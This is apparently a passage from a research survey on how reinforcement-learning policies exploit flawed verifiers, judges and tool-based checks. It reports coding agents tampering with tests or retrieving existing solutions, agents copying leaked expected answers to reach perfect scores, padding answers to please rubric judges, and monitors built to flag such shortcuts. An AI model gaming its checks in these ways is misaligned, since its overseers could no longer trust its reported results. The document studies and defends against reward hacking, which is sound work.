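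A low ratio can also mislead. The molecules that Langevin and colleagues set aside had much lower data-control scores than optimisation scores, even though no search had produced them. A policy that moved toward such molecules would show a low ratio without exploiting anything new. The developer should therefore first measure how much the verifiers disagree on ordinary cases with equally high scores.

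How accurate a verifier must be depends on its use. Wan and colleagues argue that average accuracy is enough for ranking a fixed set of attempts, but that a training reward must not have any region of wrong scores that a search can find. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* draws the same distinction between ranking finished molecules and using the score to generate them. Ranking also favours overestimated candidates, but a fixed list limits how extreme the overestimates can be.

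For the same reason, a verifier's measured error rate may no longer hold after training. Wan and colleagues recommend measuring it again on the final policy's attempts, using the same kind of labels as in the first measurement. In drug design, this would mean making and testing a sample of the search's final molecules. Robotics researchers have yet to measure how far a policy can exploit a learned verifier before the verifier's score stops tracking task performance.

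### Agents with a simulator they may ignore

In these drug-design experiments, a program sends every molecule to the predictor, but a language model with a simulator among its tools usually has to decide when to use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested how well nine models make this decision. The models had to cross a grid without falling, find their way through rooms, control a robot arm and solve a puzzle by pushing boxes. They could try any move in an exact copy of the environment before making it, so the simulator's predictions were always right.

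| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
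| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Only two models did slightly better with the simulator, while six did worse by four to eight percentage points. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate each action before taking it, performance fell further. Models that called the simulator more often within a task succeeded less often, though they may have called it more because the task was hard.

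Some of the loss may come from the experiment's rules. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated move uses up one of the agent's limited steps just as a real move does, so an agent that simulates a lot can run out of steps. But the researchers also found that some agents planned the same moves repeatedly or misread the simulator's results.

On questions about images, the simulator was a video generator, which can make mistakes. GPT-5 never used it, and only the two Llama models used it on more than 10% of questions. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point on average. Models often used the simulator to confirm a single guess, and a request that assumed something false could produce a video that made the guess look right. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible answers and choosing the one that best fits the original image. A consequence judge could similarly simulate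 the policy's action alongside several alternatives.

These agents were choosing their own actions, and a judge instructed to look for errors might use a simulator more often. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5. Still, infrequent use could remove much of the benefit of a good domain model. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the judge missed 60 errors without a tool. If it consulted a perfect domain model on 21% of those errors, the rate at which GPT-5 used its simulator, and always followed the result, it would still miss 47.

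A developer could have a program consult the domain model on every case and base the verdict on its prediction. The language model's training data would no longer determine the verdict, and its tendency to skip the tool would not matter. But training a policy on those verdicts would favor outputs that exploit the domain model's own errors, as happened with the molecule generators, and the domain model's accuracy on past cases would not show how many of those errors the policy could exploit.

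## Training a policy against a tool-based check

A tool-based check can be very accurate before anyone trains a policy on it. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that handle email, calendars and other phone apps. It compares each change an agent makes with actions that people specified in advance, and uses a language model only where the wording can vary, as in a message. In a fixed set of 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those the check approved were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. But training changes what a policy produces, so the check may later face errors that were rare or absent in that fixed set.

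### How training selects errors

In the example of 1,000 recommendations, 100 were wrong, and the judge with its tool passed 36 of them. Suppose training eliminates everything the judge rejects and leaves the proportions of the rest unchanged. The judge approved 936 recommendations, so the trained policy is wrong 36 / 936, or 3.8%, of the time, down from 10%. But the judge accepts all the errors that remain, so its false-accept rate is now 100%, as it was when the policy corrected its own drafts with the tool.

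Training can also make accepted errors more common, as it did without tools in Zhou's self-play experiment. If the judge searches the web, training can favour claims that no page addresses. Suppose the judge would still miss 60 errors without its tool, but the tool's coverage of them falls from 50% to 10%. If the judge still uses the tool properly 80% of the time,

errors that remain = 60 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 55

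A developer who measured coverage only before training would still expect 36.

This shift requires errors that the policy can aim for. If a check errs at random, correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones:

average reward for correct answers − average reward for wrong answers = 1 − false-reject rate − false-accept rate

A check with a false-reject rate of 10% and a false-accept rate of 20% accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.7. The policy learns more slowly, but in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. In one experiment they describe, a check accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check.

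A policy doesn't always learn to exploit the gaps in a tool. In one reported case, a public set of programming tests accepted some faulty programs, which inflated the training reward by about eight points. The faulty programs did not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new problems did not suffer.

### Seven flawed versions of an exact check

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on flawed checks while an exact checker scored every output. The task concerned access rules, which allow or block requests such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the data's destination. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it.

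Exact scoring is possible because there are only 124,416 possible requests. For each decision, the checker finds every minimal set of features that settles the outcome whatever values the other features take. Precision is the share of the named features that belong to at least one such set. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the explanation names, using the set it matches best. The score is then

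score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for stating the wrong decision or writing too much. If three features settle a decision and the explanation names exactly those three, it scores 1. If it names five irrelevant features as well, precision falls to 3/8 and the score to 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this check in seven ways. Before training, they gave each version pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. After training, the exact checker scored the policy on 96 decisions under rules the policy had not trained on. The policy had scored 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

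| How the check worked | Worse explanation preferred before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| One rule missing, as in an outdated rule set | 2–4% | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| A language model identified the features named | 9% | 0.87 |
| Similar features counted as the same | 3% | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Each feature misread at random 5% of the time | 4% | 0.82 |
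| Each feature misread at random 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Each feature misread at random 30% of the time | 31% | 0.64 |
| Only the decision to allow or block counted | 50% | 0.71 |
| Only recall counted | 13% | 0.69 |
| Any set of features that settles the decision counted | 21% | 0.67 and 0.64 |

The policy exploited the last two checks, neither of which penalises irrelevant features. Under the last one, the average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first of these runs, the final policy scored 0.94 on the flawed check, but its true score was 0.67.

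Frequent random misreading did as much damage, but the flawed check then scored the policy below its true level, so a developer would at least have noticed a problem. The check that looked only at the decision failed because its rewards rarely varied. The training method learns from differences in reward among eight attempts at the same task, but the policy almost always stated the right decision, so all eight attempts usually earned the same reward. As a result, the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

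The language-model judge did no measurable harm in its single run. However, it only identified which features an explanation named, and the exact rules determined whether those features were the right ones. The result supports limiting a model to reading explanations, but it is little evidence about a judge that must also decide what is true.

The outdated rule set also did little harm, even though removing a single rule can change 2% to 10% of decisions. But the final test used different rules from those in training, so it measured the policy's general habits of explanation and could not detect whether the policy had learned to ignore the missing rule. A judge with an outdated list of drug interactions might teach a policy to ignore the interactions missing from the list.

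Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different software and a second small model. In all ten runs, training against the check that accepted any sufficient set of features again led to a lower true score than training against the exact check, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. Several planned tests failed to explain why the gap was smaller. In the second model, it grew from 0.02 to 0.09 with more preparatory training, which suggests that a policy needs some competence to exploit a check.

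The measurements before training, together with a short trial run, predicted fairly well which kind of failure each check would produce. But the prepared explanations already included some that were padded with irrelevant features, and a developer can run such a test only for kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

### Coding rewards that change with the policy

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward remains effective as a policy improves, so developers must keep improving the check. The team trained coding agents on requests from real software projects, using the projects' tests as the reward. Before training, the team removed later versions of the code from the agents' environment and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

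The team then reviewed how a Qwen-Turbo model reached its solutions. Attempts that involved known shortcuts inside the environment, such as tampering with the tests, passed less often than average. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. The policy's access to information was helping it get past the tests, as it had helped agents reach the answers to BrowseComp.

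The team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, and lowers the reward when it finds a known type of shortcut. After each round of training, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts, mainly in attempts that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Shortcuts that recur go on the monitor's list for the next round. The table gives average results on three sets of software problems. The last row is the sum of the other two.

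| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in any way | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer looking only at the test results would have preferred the policy trained without the monitor. The 20-point gain in the first row is hard to interpret because the same kind of monitor was used both to train the policy and to classify passes as clean. A shortcut the monitor missed would count as a clean pass. Measuring the real gain would require a hidden check, such as having engineers review a sample of the clean passes.

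For web design, where tests can't judge a page's appearance, the team compared three judges as training rewards. With the two that did not operate the page, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The third judge planned a series of actions, a program carried them out in a live browser, and a model scored the recording and the code against a checklist. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length and test scores were higher. Gupta and Joshi write that nobody has yet studied agentic checks in training, but this experiment comes close to doing so.

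The team also used the browser judge to choose the best of four outputs for further training, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The human raters did not rely on the judge's verdicts, so this is good evidence that the judge was useful. But choosing among four outputs puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than rewarding a policy over hundreds of steps.

An agent that evaluates whole programs was harder to build. It had to break a specification into requirements and test each one. The team compared its scores with results from the original projects' test suites, which served as an approximate hidden check. Early versions often read the code without running it, and later ones sometimes fixed the program's faults before judging it or gave reasons to disregard failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four programs on 67%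 of tasks, up from 58%, but even more detailed instructions lowered that share to 60%.

### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more accurate judge stays more reliable when a policy is trained against it. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions in medicine and science, and a judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one, and neither had tools. A panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the same answers, but its marks were not used in training.

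At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited to the policy by the judge were rejected by all three panel members. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The results in science were similar. Better judgement therefore reduced the exploitation and kept it from growing. The strong judge still made the same kinds of errors as the weak judge, such as giving full credit for meeting half of a criterion.

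HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, gave similar results. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score kept rising and reached 0.316 at the end of training. Each setting had only one training run.

Even under the strong judge, the policy learned to exploit the rubric. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 86% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they compared the answers without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on accuracy or on leaving things out. The trained policy's answers became more complete but longer and less accurate. A search tool might have exposed more of the false claims, but the judge would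 have had few points to deduct for them.

### A factuality reward that held up

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a reward that relied on web evidence. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. A judge, Qwen3-32B, then compared each answer with the most relevant passages from these pages. The answer received 1 if the judge found no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so a single false detail could give an otherwise correct answer a score of 0.

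This leaves a gap, because an invented detail that no page mentions earns the full reward. The policy, Qwen3-8B, also came from the same family as the judge. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the results in other ways. For long answers, GPT-4.1 split the text into claims, and a smaller version of GPT-4.1 checked whether separately retrieved passages supported each claim. For short questions, they used answer keys.

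| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to general factual questions | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers to graduate-level science questions | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Average score on ten tests of knowledge and other skills | 61.6 | 62.2 |

The share of unsupported claims did not rise, so the policy had not mainly learned to invent details that no page mentions. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, much of the improvement came from the policy responding "I don't know", which it did on 55% of the general questions. When it had to give an answer, it was about as accurate as before.

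The policy could still exploit the reward, because a short or evasive answer contradicts nothing. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for departing from the original model, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers. A stronger penalty prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any of the ten skill tests fell by more than 10%, so those tests were not entirely independent measures of the result.

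How the judge scored the evidence also mattered. Another reward used the same collected pages but was based on the share of claims that the pages supported. The policy learned to add true but irrelevant statements or to make only general claims. In a test, the rate at which a judge preferred the policy's answers to another model's fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the yes-or-no reward, it was 53.9%.

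### A perfect score from leaked answers

Tools can also give an agent access to the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites the instructions of an agent or a judge and keeps the changes that score best. The agents under test scored 47 out of 47 on contract-analysis cases. They had access to files and copied the expected answers from earlier evaluation results in their workspace. In a clean workspace without tools, the score was 32 out of 47 (68.1%). The clean run removed the leaked answers and all the tools at once, so some of the drop may have come from losing tools that also helped with honest work.

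A faulty test case exposed the copying. Its answer key listed an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would report. Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose and investigates any perfect score. These cases can reveal leaked answers regardless of how they leaked, but they don't detect a system that exploits the judge's preferences. On another occasion, the optimiser filled an agent's explanations with vocabulary the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, although the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts.

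Fixed programs can also contain exploitable errors. In an early system that tuned a judge to agree with human ratings from 1 to 5, a program filled in a 3 whenever it couldn't read the judge's output. The optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a meaningless placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, every rating became a 3, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the change.

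Wahi recommends setting some cases aside and keeping all information about them from the optimiser. On the largest set, performance rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that guided the changes and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back, so most of the improvement appears to be real. Most of the other sets had only four to eight held-back cases, too few to detect anything but large failures.

### What the check's own record cannot reveal

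Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers need outside information of this kind. They assume that the check never changes and that the developer has everything training produces, including every output and verdict and the policy's parameters and probabilities.

Suppose the check accepts two kinds of output, A and B, but only one of them is correct. The training record is the same whichever one it is, because the check accepts both. A correction that makes B rarer would help if B is wrong, but would remove correct outputs if B is correct. No calculation based on the record can tell which is true, so none can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct outputs. The same holds for a check with tools, because repeating the same search only adds more verdicts of the same kind.

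The proof rules out a guarantee, but a developer may still find useful warning signs. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's ordinary answers with those it gave when it could see the rubric. As the two became more alike, the panel's scores rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. Under the weak judge, this similarity stopped increasing at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the judge's own scores kept rising. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but the relation may not hold for another policy or rubric.

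Moya and colleagues propose using true labels for some of the accepted outputs. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so

acceptance rate = rate of correct outputs + rate of accepted errors

The developer calculates a change to the policy that would make the labelled errors rarer, then removes any part of it that would affect the acceptance rate. If the check never rejects a correct output, any reduction in accepted errors from this correction must come with an equal increase in correct outputs at each step.

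The researchers tested this on a very small model that had to replace digits according to given rules, with a check that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when the researchers labelled every accepted output, and 95.2% when they labelled a quarter of them.

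The guarantee requires labels that cover all the accepted errors the policy makes. Partial labelling was enough in this test, where the policy had one obvious way to cheat that would appear in almost any sample. Rare errors are much harder to catch. If one accepted output in 1,000 has a particular fault, a random audit of 100 accepted outputs has less than a 10% chance of including an example. Labelling a quarter of all outputs is easy for strings of digits but may be impossible for medical advice that takes months to prove right or wrong.

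Occasional use of a correct check may not be enough either. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers alternated a flawed check with a correct one. Using the correct check every ten steps did not prevent the worst failures. Using it every two steps prevented them, but the policy kept producing the feature that the flawed check rewarded.

Once a developer uses labels to correct a policy, those labels can no longer serve as a hidden check on it. The developer needs a second set to measure the result, just as drug designers need a control predictor that doesn't guide the search. The second set also becomes less useful as a check if the developer uses it to decide when to stop training or which policy to keep, because this favors policies whose errors the labels miss.
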